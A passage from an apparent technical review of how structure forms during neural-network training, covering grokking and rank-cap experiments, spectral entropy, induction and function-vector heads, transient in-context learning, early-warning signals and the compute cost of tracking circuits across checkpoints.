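| Two matrices narrow less than one checkpoint apart | The order is unresolved | Compare the dates within each run and save checkpoints more often |
| Ablating a subspace matters only late in training | The network has begun to use it, or it used other directions earlier | Find the subspace again at each checkpoint |
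| Weight updates have low rank near the transition | The network may be leaving a saddle | Measure the curvature and repeat with different initial scales and a negative control |

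## Testing whether the change in structure causes the transition

In the modular-addition transformer, three of the matrices narrow while test accuracy is rising. The narrowing might cause the generalization, the generalization might cause the narrowing, or weight decay might cause both. More checkpoints would show more precisely when these changes happen, but not which explanation is correct.

Statistical tests on ordinary training runs have the same limit. Mehendale and Chopra applied Granger tests, which check whether the past of one series helps predict another, to their simpler network. Changes in test accuracy helped predict changes in effective rank in all 15 seeds, and the reverse held in at most 6. They point out that accuracy stays at 100% for most of training, so the tests mostly reflect which quantity moved first.

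Ablating part of a trained network shows whether the network uses that part, but not whether the part's formation caused the ability to develop. Barez and colleagues argue this for induction heads, noting that the network might have learned the ability another way without them. A part that the trained network does not need may also have mattered during training. The small transformer in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* has eight heads in its second layer. Removing any one of them after training hardly changed accuracy, except for the strongest, whose removal lowered it by about 1%. But training the network with only one second-layer head delayed the transition, whichever head was kept, so the additional heads had sped up learning.

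### Forcing, blocking or moving a change

A causal test reruns training with the suspected change altered and everything else kept as similar as possible.

| Intervention | If the change drives the transition | If the change only accompanies it |
|---|---|---|
| force the change early | the transition comes earlier | the transition does not come earlier |
| block the change | the transition comes late or never | the transition comes on time |
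| move the change | the transition moves with it | the transition stays where it was |

Blocking the change in structure gives the weakest evidence, because almost any disturbance can slow training. Disturbances can also speed it up by accident, but this is less likely. The intervention therefore needs a control that has the same side effects without the change in structure. The researcher should write down the predicted effect before training and check afterwards that the intervention altered the quantity it was meant to alter. The earlier advice on dating the onset, running several seeds and counting failed runs applies here too.

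The intervention can begin partway through training. Barez and colleagues describe forked runs, which continue training several copies of one checkpoint and vary a single factor between them. For grokking, forking before the transition begins would let every copy start from the same network that has already memorized the training data.

Researchers can compare where two copies of a model end up by measuring the loss along the straight line between their final weights. Copies forked early and trained on different random batches may end in regions separated by high loss, while copies forked later tend to end in the same region. An intervention may therefore have less effect once the outcome has settled. Two copies may still use different mechanisms even if the loss stays low along the line between them.

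### Capping the rank

If narrowing drove grokking, removing directions in advance should make grokking come sooner. Mehendale and Chopra tested this by replacing one weight matrix of the transformer with a product:

W = A B

Training adjusts two matrices, A and B, whose product AB replaces W. A has r columns and B has r rows, so the rank of W can't exceed r. The initial values of A and B were scaled so that the entries of AB had the same variance as those of the original matrix. The control uses r = 128, which keeps the product form but doesn't limit the rank. Each setting was run with five seeds for 25,000 steps.

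| Matrix written as a product | r | Runs that grokked | Average onset of those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 5 of 5 | 10,500 |
| W_in | 128 (control) | 5 of 5 | 14,100 |
| W_in | 32 | 5 of 5 | 14,350 |
| W_in | 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 |
| W_in | 16 | 3 of 5 | 16,417 |
| W_in | 8 | 1 of 5 | 12,500 |
| W_E | 128 (control) | 5 of 5 | 18,050 |
| W_E | 32 | 1 of 5 | 15,750 |
| W_E | 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 |
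| W_E | 16 | 0 of 5 | – |
| W_E | 8 | 0 of 5 | – |

The finished solution needs about 13 directions of W_in, so caps of 32, 24 and 16 leave room for it. With a cap of 32, grokking began when it did in the control. Caps of 24 and 16 delayed grokking on average and made it less reliable. Training was more sensitive to caps on the embedding. The finished solution needs only about eight directions of W_E, but 15 of the 20 runs with a capped W_E failed to grok.

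The averages cover only the runs that grokked, so a cap of 8 on W_in seems to speed up grokking, although it clearly did harm. The averages are also noisy. The onsets have standard deviations of 4,095 steps in the control and 5,730 with W_in capped at 32, so the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 3,150 steps. The experiment could therefore miss a speed-up of a few thousand steps, and the delays of about 2,200 and 2,300 steps at caps of 24 and 16 are also within the noise. The number of failed runs is better evidence that low rank does not help, but it also varies by chance, since it makes a cap of 24 on W_E look gentler than a cap of 32, which is implausible.

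A network may need more directions to reach the solution than to store it. Three thousand steps before the onset, the outputs of the uncapped networks depended on 27 to 53 directions of each matrix, more than a cap of 16 allows. Mehendale and Chopra did not test this explanation. A lower cap also reduces the number of trainable weights, for W_in from about 82,000 at r = 128 to 20,000 at r = 32, so the capped networks differ from the control in more than the number of directions they can use.

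### Why the factorized control is necessary

Writing a matrix as a product changes training even when the rank is unlimited. In Mehendale and Chopra's simpler network, this change alone made grokking happen 7.5 times sooner. The factors were 7.2 and 8.4 on their two other tasks.

| First weight matrix | Average onset | Compared with the ordinary matrix | Compared with the control |
|---|---|---|---|
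| ordinary | 12,483 | – | – |
| product, r = 128 (control) | 1,667 | 7.5 times sooner | – |
| product, r = 64 | 2,450 | 5.1 times sooner | 1.5 times later |
| product, r = 32 | 4,133 | 3.0 times sooner | 2.5 times later |

Compared with the control, tighter rank caps delay grokking, and networks with r = 16 or less did not grok within 100,000 steps. Without the control, a researcher would wrongly conclude from the same runs that low rank speeds up grokking at least threefold. In the transformer, the researcher would instead overstate the delay caused by the cap. Capping the rank of W_in at 32 seems to delay grokking by 3,850 steps compared with the ordinary network, but nearly all of that delay also appears in the control.

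Mehendale and Chopra mention two known mechanisms that could explain these effects. A step in A changes W by that step multiplied by B, so the product moves faster along directions in which the factors are already large. This can speed up training. Weight decay also acts differently on the factors. Writing ‖A‖² for the sum of the squared entries,

‖A‖² + ‖B‖² ≥ 2 × (sum of the singular values of AB)

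Suppose W has singular values of 3 and 1. Their squares add up to 10, the same as for a matrix with a single singular value of 3.16, so ordinary weight decay penalizes the two matrices equally. When weight decay is applied to the factors instead, the smallest possible penalty is 8 for the first matrix and 6.3 for the second, which favours the matrix with one direction. This pressure is negligible at the simpler network's weight decay of 0.01 and strong at the transformer's 1.0, which is consistent with the product form speeding up one network and slowing the other. The transformer's control therefore already has some pressure towards low rank, so the comparison tests only the hard limit on rank.

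Adding a penalty on the sum of the singular values to the loss avoids the product form. In the simpler network, this penalty reduced the effective rank of the first matrix at step 11,500 from 115.9 to 78.5 and delayed the onset from step 12,700 to step 16,200. Weaker penalties had almost no effect on the onset, and penalties three or more times stronger prevented learning. This network needs most of its directions to produce its outputs, so the penalty may simply have obstructed the solution. For the same reason, Mehendale and Chopra give less weight to the simpler network's rank caps than to the transformer's.

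They also nearly blocked compression. Raising the simpler network's weight decay from 0 to 0.1 reduced the late fall in effective rank from 14.9% to 0.5%, but moved the onset of grokking only from 12,700 to 13,400. Compression follows the onset in this network, so it could not have caused grokking there, and this result shows that the network can grok with almost no compression.

### Does a fall in spectral entropy drive grokking?

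Truong, Truong and colleagues (April 2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*. They argue that a collapse in spectral entropy is the proximate driver of the delay. (This is a separate paper from Truong's audit of values measured at the onset.) They collect the vectors that enter the output layer for 512 training examples and compute their covariance matrix. Spectral entropy is the entropy of the shares of the variance along the matrix's d eigenvectors, calculated as for effective rank and then divided by ln d. It is 1 if the variance is spread evenly and 0 if it lies along one direction. Raising d to the power of the entropy converts it into a number of directions. With d = 128, the starting value of about 0.78 corresponds to 44 directions, and a value of 0.609 to 19.

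Truong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 97, using 20% of the pairs for training and ten seeds. They defined the onset of generalization as 99% test accuracy, which the networks reached after 14,360 steps on average. In every run, the entropy dropped steeply before the onset, on average 1,020 steps earlier. They call the average entropy at the onset, 0.609, a critical threshold and report that every run crosses it before generalizing. But the values at the onset ranged from 0.584 to 0.654, so at least one run generalized while its entropy was still above 0.609. The lead of 1,020 steps is measured from the first drop of more than 0.05 over a window of five measurements, not from when the entropy crosses 0.609.

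To test causation, they mixed the vectors at every training step before calculating the loss:

mixed vector = 0.9 × (own vector) + 0.1 × (vector of another example in the batch)

They also ran a version that rescaled the weights to follow their size in ordinary training, in case mixing delayed grokking by changing that size.

| Training | Runs that grokked | Average onset |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 10 of 10 | 14,360 |
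| mixing | 10 of 10 | 19,420 |
| mixing, with the weights rescaled | 28 of 30 | 22,664 |

Truong and colleagues report delays of 5,020 steps for mixing (p = 0.044) and 8,304 steps for mixing with rescaling (p = 0.00005). They conclude that the entropy collapse, rather than the size of the weights, is the main driver.

The delay is real evidence that mixing slows grokking, but mixing does not act on entropy alone. If the output layer is linear, mixing the vectors also mixes the logits, so each example receives a tenth of the logits of another example, which usually has a different answer. The network has to overcome this interference whatever happens to its entropy. Nor does mixing directly spread the variance. If the two examples are unrelated, the covariance matrix of the mixed vectors is

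(0.9² + 0.1²) × (original covariance) = 0.82 × (original covariance)

Mixing shrinks every eigenvalue by the same factor, which leaves the shares of the variance, and so the entropy, unchanged. It can therefore keep the entropy high only by changing how the network learns, and that change could delay grokking in other ways. Truong and colleagues acknowledge possible side effects on the gradients and the optimizer, and they call their evidence interventional instead of causal. Their rescaled runs rule out one alternative explanation, but the paper has no counterpart to the factorized control, such as a run with equally disruptive noise that still lets the entropy fall.

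They also report that all ten networks still grokked when mixing kept the entropy from falling below 0.609, so crossing that value can't be necessary. It isn't sufficient either, because in a network without attention, trained on addition modulo 41, the entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15 while test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps. Truong and colleagues attribute the failure to the architecture, but Mehendale and Chopra's networks without attention did grok, even with ReLU neurons, so the training setup probably matters as well.

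Mehendale and Chopra measure the effective rank of a weight matrix, while Truong and colleagues measure the entropy of activations, which also depend on the inputs. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) has two equally strong directions, but if every input lies along (1, 1), so does every output. Mehendale and Chopra forced the effective rank to be low and found that the network generalized no sooner. Truong and colleagues tried to keep the activations from concentrating and found that generalization was delayed. Both results would hold if the activations had to concentrate before the network could generalize, but a low effective rank did not make them concentrate sooner.

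The data are therefore compatible, but the explanations for the delay differ. The rank-cap experiment is better controlled, and its results are evidence against low-rank weights as a cause. Measuring activation entropy in rank-capped networks would connect the two experiments. If entropy fell early in those networks and they still did not grok sooner, it would be hard to argue that the fall in entropy causes grokking. Truong and colleagues list tracking both kinds of spectrum together as future work.

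### Smeared keys and syntactic attention

The best-known early intervention on a transition is Olsson and colleagues' 2022 change to the architecture, which let each key mix in the key of the previous token. These "smeared" keys have the form

key at position j = m × (own key) + (1 − m) × (key at position j − 1)

With m = 0, a head that looks for B finds the position after B, which holds the token to copy, so a single layer is enough. The change gave one-layer models the in-context learning they otherwise lack and, according to Barez and colleagues, made the transition come earlier in deeper models. We would expect this if the transition is delayed until the previous token's identity is available, and ablating the finished model could not have shown it. However, every head can use smeared keys for any purpose, so some of the improvement could come from other uses of the previous token.

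Work published in 2024 by Chen and colleagues, which Barez and colleagues also discuss, blocked a structure instead of supplying it. They trained BERT, which learns by filling in hidden words. Early in training, some of its heads abruptly begin to attend between grammatically linked words, such as a verb and its subject, and the model's grammatical accuracy rises afterwards. The researchers added a term to the loss:

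total loss = prediction loss + λ × (attention between grammatically linked words)

For each linked pair, the added term uses the largest attention weight that any head gives in each direction. A positive λ suppresses the attention structure and a negative λ encourages it. Suppressing the structure delayed the grammatical ability. When the researchers moved the structure to other points in training, the ability still appeared after it.

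Comparing only finished models would have been misleading. Across 25 BERT models trained from different seeds, the strength of the structure did not correlate with grammatical accuracy. But all 25 had formed the structure, with scores ranging only from about 0.38 to 0.46, so the comparison included no model without it.

On most of the grammar tests, accuracy was highest after a brief suppression and lowest when suppression lasted until the model had begun to develop an alternative strategy. The researchers accept that the penalty might also affect some closely related structure, which could be the real cause.

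Later work has moved from explaining transitions to controlling what forms during training. Barez and colleagues describe smeared keys as a forerunner of gradient routing (2024), which lets only chosen weights learn from chosen data so that an ability forms in a known place. Other researchers filter the training data or steer activations during fine-tuning. Barez and colleagues know of no system that can monitor a training run at scale, intervene when a measure leaves its allowed range and check the result. Most evidence that internal changes give early warning of new abilities still comes from analyzing finished runs.

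### Clamping parts of an induction circuit

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* extended the idea by intervening on separate steps of one circuit. In its task, the network reads two labeled items, then one of them again, and must give that item's label. For example, the answer to A 0 B 1 A is 0. Before the transition, the network has learned only to choose between the two labels in the sequence, so its accuracy is about 50%.

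Throughout training, the researchers clamped chosen activations, holding them at the values they have in a working circuit while the other parts learned normally. They clamped activations because fixing the weights at their final values was not enough. They kept only one head in the second layer to avoid effects from several heads.

| Steps clamped | Steps left to learn | Loss during training |
|---|---|---|
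| none | all | plateau, then a transition lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| first-layer attention to the previous token | all others | similar transition |
| all first-layer steps | matching and copying | sharper transition, about 75,000 iterations |
| copying | first layer and matching | small plateau, then a transition of about 50,000 iterations |
| first layer and copying | matching | nearly smooth |
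| first layer and matching | copying | smooth |

They conclude that three subcircuits interact: one that copies the previous token forward in the first layer, one that matches the query to the right key, and one that copies the label to the output. Earlier work focused on the first two and assumed that copying the label was easy.

Adding a third number to the earlier saddle example shows why the combination is abrupt. The output becomes abc, with a target of 1 and a loss of ½(1 − abc)². The slope for a is proportional to bc, so a barely changes while b and c are small. The table shows how long the output takes to reach 10% and 90% of the target with very small training steps, when the learned numbers start at 0.1 and the others are clamped at 1.

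| Numbers left to learn | Time to 10% | Time to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 2.2 |
| a and b | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| a, b and c | 8.0 | 10.0 |

The rise from 10% to 90% takes about the same time in every row, but the delay before it grows, so the rise looks sudden on the scale of the whole run. A number that is learned smoothly on its own stays nearly unchanged for most of the run because its learning depends on the others.

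### Looking for "the" responsible part

When all three subcircuits learn together, each can appear to change at the transition, because each starts to matter only when the others are partly in place. When a researcher isolates one, the sudden change disappears. The abruptness comes from the interaction between the subcircuits, so neither observation identifies one of them as the cause.

Which part determines the timing also depends on the data. Increasing the number of different items in the training sequences delayed only the matching subcircuit, while increasing the number of labels delayed only the copying one. Both changes delayed the whole transition. Two researchers who varied different properties of the data could therefore correctly identify different parts as the bottleneck in their own networks.

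Redundant heads are another complication. The network's induction heads contribute additively, and the strongest head alone reached about 98% accuracy, as did the other seven together. Barez and colleagues cite the paper for the claim that the sharp transition comes from the combined effect of many heads that each change gradually. But networks with a single second-layer head still had a sharp transition, whichever head it was, so adding up heads can't explain the abrupt change. The experiments instead support the explanation that the gradual parts are the steps within a circuit, and that each step is gradual only when the others are already in place.

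Barez and colleagues' practical warning still holds, since a study of individual components can correctly find only gradual change. It would be better to ask which parts shorten the plateau if supplied from the start, and which combinations still produce a jump when left to learn, than to ask which part jumped. For modular addition, a researcher could clamp the embedding to the cosines and sines of a finished network and let the heads and neurons learn as usual. If the plateau disappeared, the embedding would be a bottleneck in that network. If the plateau only became shorter, the next step would be to clamp the heads as well.

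## How far results from small transformers extend

Most results so far come from networks with one or two layers that learned a single artificial task. Larger models differ in architecture, training data and how long they train. Any of these differences can change which parts reorganize, or whether a given measure detects the change.

### The same task in two architectures

Mehendale and Chopra trained a transformer and a simpler network on addition modulo 97, and both grokked. During the transition, the transformer's output counts fell to about a tenth of the available directions, while the simpler network's stayed above 120 out of 128. Mehendale and Chopra attribute the difference to how each network reads the two numbers.

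The transformer's embedding needs only about eight directions, two for each of its main frequencies. The attention heads write to nearly the same directions that W_in reads, so the neurons' input lies in a small subspace. During the transition, the network drops the directions its outputs don't need, along with the memorized sums.

The simpler network has no embedding. Its input is a list of 194 zeros and ones, with one 1 marking a and another marking b, so its first matrix has to convert both numbers into cosines and sines. Each frequency therefore needs four directions, a cosine and a sine for each number. These networks also spread 99% of their first-layer Fourier power over about 45 of the 48 possible frequencies. Those frequencies would need 180 directions, but the matrix has only 128, so the solution has no small group of directions to narrow to.

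Loss and weight decay do not explain the gap. Even with cross-entropy, the simpler network narrowed only well after the onset. Mehendale and Chopra then raised this network's weight decay until its weights shrank as fast as the transformer's. Grokking came earlier, at step 2,300 instead of step 10,100, but the final output count was 118.4 instead of 69.6. Raising weight decay further prevented learning.

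A direct test of the explanation would add an embedding to the simpler network. Truong's audit is close to this test because its main networks have an embedding and a single layer of neurons. These networks' embeddings compressed, but mostly after the onset. A learned embedding may therefore make a compact solution possible without determining when the network reaches it.

The number of directions thus depends on the architecture and the task as well as on the transition. A language model has an embedding, but its matrices are used for thousands of features at once. If it gains an ability that uses eight directions out of 768, output counts measured on ordinary text may hardly change. Measuring the counts only on examples that the transition affects would be more sensitive. Mehendale and Chopra leave open whether language models have similarly compact subspaces.

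### The same computation in different heads

The heads that carry out a computation can also change while the computation stays the same. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. Each model has 154 public checkpoints spread over 300 billion training tokens. For each of four simple tasks, including the name-completion task with Mary and John, they searched every checkpoint for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

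In Pythia-160M, head 6 in layer 4 became a name-mover head after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. Head 9 in layer 5 promoted the next item in a sequence, such as 12 after 11. It lost this behaviour towards the end of training, as head 0 in layer 11 gained it. The model's performance on the tasks did not fall.

Tigges and colleagues then tested whether the algorithm had changed too. At the end of training, the name-completion circuit has three steps:

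1. Induction heads and, in the larger models, duplicate-token heads detect the repeated name.
2. Inhibition heads pass on which name it is and where it stands.
3. Name-mover heads use this information to attend to the other name and copy it. Copy-suppression heads lower the logit of the repeated name.

For each step, they used path patching to calculate

share = effect of ablating the step's heads / effect of ablating all heads that could supply the same input

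If cutting the inhibition heads' contribution to the name movers lowers the logit difference by 1.5, and cutting the contribution of all earlier heads lowers it by 2.5, the inhibition heads' share is 60%. In models with 160 million to 2.8 billion weights, such shares generally stayed above 50% once the circuit had formed and did not shift sharply when individual heads changed roles.

This is good evidence that the algorithm persisted, but the test is biased towards that conclusion. The three steps come from the finished circuit, so the test could miss a second algorithm that works alongside it and accounts for some of the remaining share. The tasks are also easy enough for small models, and all the models were trained on the same data. Tigges and colleagues think the results might differ for harder tasks, which allow more possible algorithms.

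### Induction heads that become function-vector heads

A head can also take on a new role that supports a related ability. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, studied function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task that a prompt demonstrates. For example, a prompt containing ten pairs of words and their opposites demonstrates the task of finding opposites.

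1. Average a head's output over many prompts that demonstrate the same task.
2. Shuffle the answers within each prompt, so that the examples no longer show the task.
3. Insert the average output into the runs on shuffled prompts, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.

If the probability rises from 0.05 to 0.12, the function-vector score is 0.07.

Yin and Steinhardt measured induction and function-vector scores at eight checkpoints in each of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that ended with high function-vector scores had earlier reached induction scores as high as those of dedicated induction heads, which later fell. Heads that ended as induction heads never had high function-vector scores.

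Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism. Alternatively, the same heads may do both jobs, and their induction scores may fall only because their attention serves more purposes. Removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still lowered accuracy considerably, which is evidence against this alternative. But the stepping-stone account does not explain the function-vector heads that never had high induction scores. Removing induction heads during training, before the function-vector heads form, would test the stepping-stone account.

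The importance of induction heads and function-vector heads also changed with model size. Yin and Steinhardt measured few-shot accuracy, how often a model answers correctly after seeing examples in its prompt. Both types of head mattered about equally in the model with 70 million weights. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads reduced accuracy only slightly more than removing random heads did, as long as the strongest function-vector heads stayed in place.

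A transition dated by Olsson and colleagues' in-context learning score may not coincide with the start of few-shot learning, because in models with more than 345 million weights, induction heads affected that score more than function-vector heads did.

### Structures that fade or form late

A transition can also reverse. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) continued a training set-up that earlier researchers had stopped after 500,000 steps. The network had learned to read labels from the examples in its input, and this in-context learning had looked permanent in the shorter runs. With longer training, the network gradually switched to labels memorized in its weights, even when the examples were enough to solve the task. The training loss kept falling during the switch.

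Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, offer an explanation based on a two-layer transformer with 2.65 million weights. Each input sequence contained 16 noisy examples of a linear rule, and the network had to predict each output from the examples before it. When the training rules came from a fixed set of intermediate size, the network first moved towards ridge regression, a general method that also works for new rules. It then specialized in the training rules, and its loss on new rules rose again.

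Carroll and colleagues propose that training trades loss against complexity, and that the balance shifts over time. In the Bayesian theory behind the local learning coefficient λ, the preferred solution after n examples is the one with the smallest value of

n × loss + λ ln n

The table applies this to two invented solutions.

| Solution | Loss | λ | Value at n = 1,000 | Value at n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
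| general | 0.20 | 20 | 338 | 20,230 |
| memorizing | 0.19 | 100 | 881 | 20,151 |

The formula favors the simpler solution at first and the more accurate one later, because its loss term grows faster than its complexity term. Gradient descent is not Bayesian inference, so the formula is an analogy for what happens during training. Estimates of the learning coefficient in the trained transformers supported the analogy.

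Whether an earlier circuit lasts can depend on a detail of the training data. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that in-context learning persisted when the item in the question was identical to its example in the context.

Other structures form so late that shorter runs would miss them. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) counted the heads that retrieve information from long texts at 45 checkpoints of OLMo-2. The number stayed at about 100 for the first 2 trillion training tokens, then rose sharply to between 300 and 449. The Pythia runs end at 300 billion tokens, well before this rise. The result comes from a single OLMo-2 run, so the timing may depend on that run's settings.

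### Claims about roles

Because of such changes, claims about roles are more likely to hold than claims about numbered heads. "Head 6 in layer 4 copies the name" is true of Pythia-160M for only part of its training, while "name-mover heads copy the name" remains true after a different head takes over. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, similarly argue that if the neurons in a mechanism keep changing, a statement about one numbered neuron describes an implementation detail. In the small retrieval study, different heads of the same layer took the same role in different seeds.

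To support a claim about a role, a researcher has to check every head at every checkpoint with a test that any head could pass. The combined effect of the heads that pass then shows whether the role persists. The researcher still needs to record the head numbers, because an ablation acts on particular heads. The researcher also needs models trained from different seeds, since Biderman and colleagues cite several cases in which even the high-level mechanism varied between models.

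Researchers can also follow a computation without identifying the parts of the network that perform it. Carroll and colleagues recorded each network's outputs on 512 fixed sequences at every checkpoint, and used singular value decomposition to find the main directions along which the outputs varied. One direction separated the general solution from the memorizing one. This approach works across networks with different attention heads, but it doesn't locate the change inside the network, and the two main directions captured only 27.5% of the variation.

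### What carries over to language-model pretraining

The training conditions of the grokking transformer and of Pythia are very different.

| | Grokking transformer | Pythia |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | about 2,800 sums | about 300 billion tokens of text |
| Data in each step | the whole training set | about 2 million tokens |
| Times the model sees each example | 25,000 | about once |

A small network trained on each sum thousands of times can memorize the sums long before it generalizes. A language model makes about one pass over its training text, which leaves much less room for such a delay. Another difference is that the small networks are trained with strong weight decay, which removes the memorized part. Barez and colleagues conclude that no study has shown that the quantitative results of grokking experiments transfer directly to large-scale pretraining. For example, the 900-step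 delay between the onset and the steepest fall in effective rank should not serve as an estimate for a language model.

Some qualitative findings seem to carry over, such as structure forming before the ability it supports. Besides the grammatical attention in BERT, Barez and colleagues cite fact-recall circuits that formed while performance was on a plateau. Biderman and colleagues report that language models of different sizes and architectures learn simple statistics first, such as the frequencies of single tokens, then pairs, then triples.

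Weights also keep changing after a new function appears, as they did in the grokking networks. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) tracked Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M at 22 checkpoints each. Previous-token and induction behaviour appeared within a short window early in training. A measure of how the previous-token head's weights encode position then rose slowly, from 0.500 to 0.578.

The timing of a transition transfers less well. Tigges and colleagues found that induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion training tokens in most of their models, but these models share the same data and batch size. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) varied both batch size and context length. Smaller batches and shorter contexts made the transition happen at a later step but after fewer tokens. The transition therefore has no fixed step or token count across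 training setups.

### Measures from hindsight and predictions in advance

Most of the measures in the earlier sections, like the shares that Tigges and colleagues calculated, are based on the finished network. A measure built from the final mechanism tends to show that mechanism forming gradually, and it can't be used on runs whose outcome nobody knows yet.

Early-warning signals found in small networks may not extend to other settings. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* summarizes experiments in which the curvature of the loss began to rise 600 to 1,600 steps before generalization. *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026) reports a signal that separates grokking runs from others 100 to 200 epochs early. However, the signal crosses its critical value in opposite directions on the two tasks studied, so a researcher would not know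 which direction to expect on a new task.

A fairer test fixes the alarm rule before applying it to new runs. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) did this with 5 grokking and 12 non-grokking runs from new seeds. Five grokking runs are too few for strong evidence, because even if all five triggered the alarm, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate would reach down to about 48%. The test also left out runs with the strongest weight decay, which generalized early. The alarm is meant only to mark stretches of training for closer inspection.

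*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) goes further and reports forecasts for individual runs, including some made in a blind test registered in advance. The method uses weight size and the timing of changes in the network's representations. A spectral indicator that needed no labels looked promising at first but failed when the researchers tried to confirm it. Most singular-value measures in this field have not faced such a test and could fail too.

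Researchers have also made successful predictions about other aspects of training:

- Scaling laws predict a model's final loss from its size and the amount of computation before training begins.
- An account of grokking as competition between a memorizing and a generalizing circuit predicted ungrokking, in which a network that had generalized loses the ability when training continues on too little data. Experiments confirmed this.
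- A law fitted to fine-tuned small models predicted whether an ability would have emerged in models trained with up to four times more computation.
- The batch size, the context size and the rate at which token pairs repeat predict when induction heads form, but they give the same date for every seed.

Predicting which text a model will memorize has been less successful. Biderman and colleagues consider the problem unsolved, although checkpoints from partway through a run predict the final model's memorization better than smaller finished models do. Forecasts of loss, ability or timing do not identify which head or matrix will change.

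### How cost grows with models and checkpoints

Computation grows with model size much faster for some techniques than for others. The table compares Wang and colleagues' two-layer model, which has eight heads per layer, with Pythia-2.8B, which has 32 layers of 32 heads. The figures are per checkpoint, and the last row assumes Wang and colleagues' sampling settings.

| Technique | Unit of work | Two-layer model | Pythia-2.8B |
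|---|---|---|---|
| Ablating every head separately | one pass over the test text per head | 16 | 1,024 |
| Patching every edge between heads | one patched run per edge | 192 | about 1.5 million |
| Estimating all edges from gradients | passes through the model | a fixed number | the same number |
| Learning coefficient of every head | 800 training steps per head | 12,800 | 819,200 |

Each pass also takes longer in the larger model, and all the figures must be multiplied by the number of checkpoints. Exact edge patching would take about 235 million runs for Pythia's 154 checkpoints. Measuring the learning coefficients at a single checkpoint would take more than five times as many steps as the whole training run, which had 143,000. Tigges and colleagues therefore used gradient estimates, but they still left out the models with 6.9 and 12 billion weights because of the computation required.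 They ran the path-patching tests on only about a third of the checkpoints in their larger models.

Singular value decomposition needs no text, so it remains the easiest measurement to repeat on larger models. The computation for a square matrix grows with the cube of its width, so doubling the width multiplies it by eight. Counting directions by truncation, which keeps only the top k, also requires many runs of the model. For a matrix of width 2,560, trying every k would take 2,560 runs, while repeatedly halving the range of possible values would take about 12. The halving method is safe only if the error falls steadily as k rises.

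Recording neuron activations takes one pass over the inputs per checkpoint, but ablating neurons one at a time takes one pass per neuron. Learned features take more compute because each new dictionary must be trained. Training a crosscoder on three checkpoints takes roughly 12 GPU-hours for one layer of a model with about a billion weights, so covering all 154 checkpoints in groups of three would take more than 600 GPU-hours.

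Storage limits the choice of checkpoints. At 32 bits per weight, all the checkpoints of Pythia-2.8B take up about 1.7 terabytes, yet they are too sparse for some purposes. In *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, the previous-token score jumped from 0.37 at step 512 to 0.95 at step 1,000, and Pythia has no checkpoint in between. The checkpoints in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) are 2,000 to 5,000 steps apart, too far to resolve the earliest induction-head transition. Retraining with denser checkpoints would close such gaps, but it is far less practical for a language model with billions of weights than for a small transformer.
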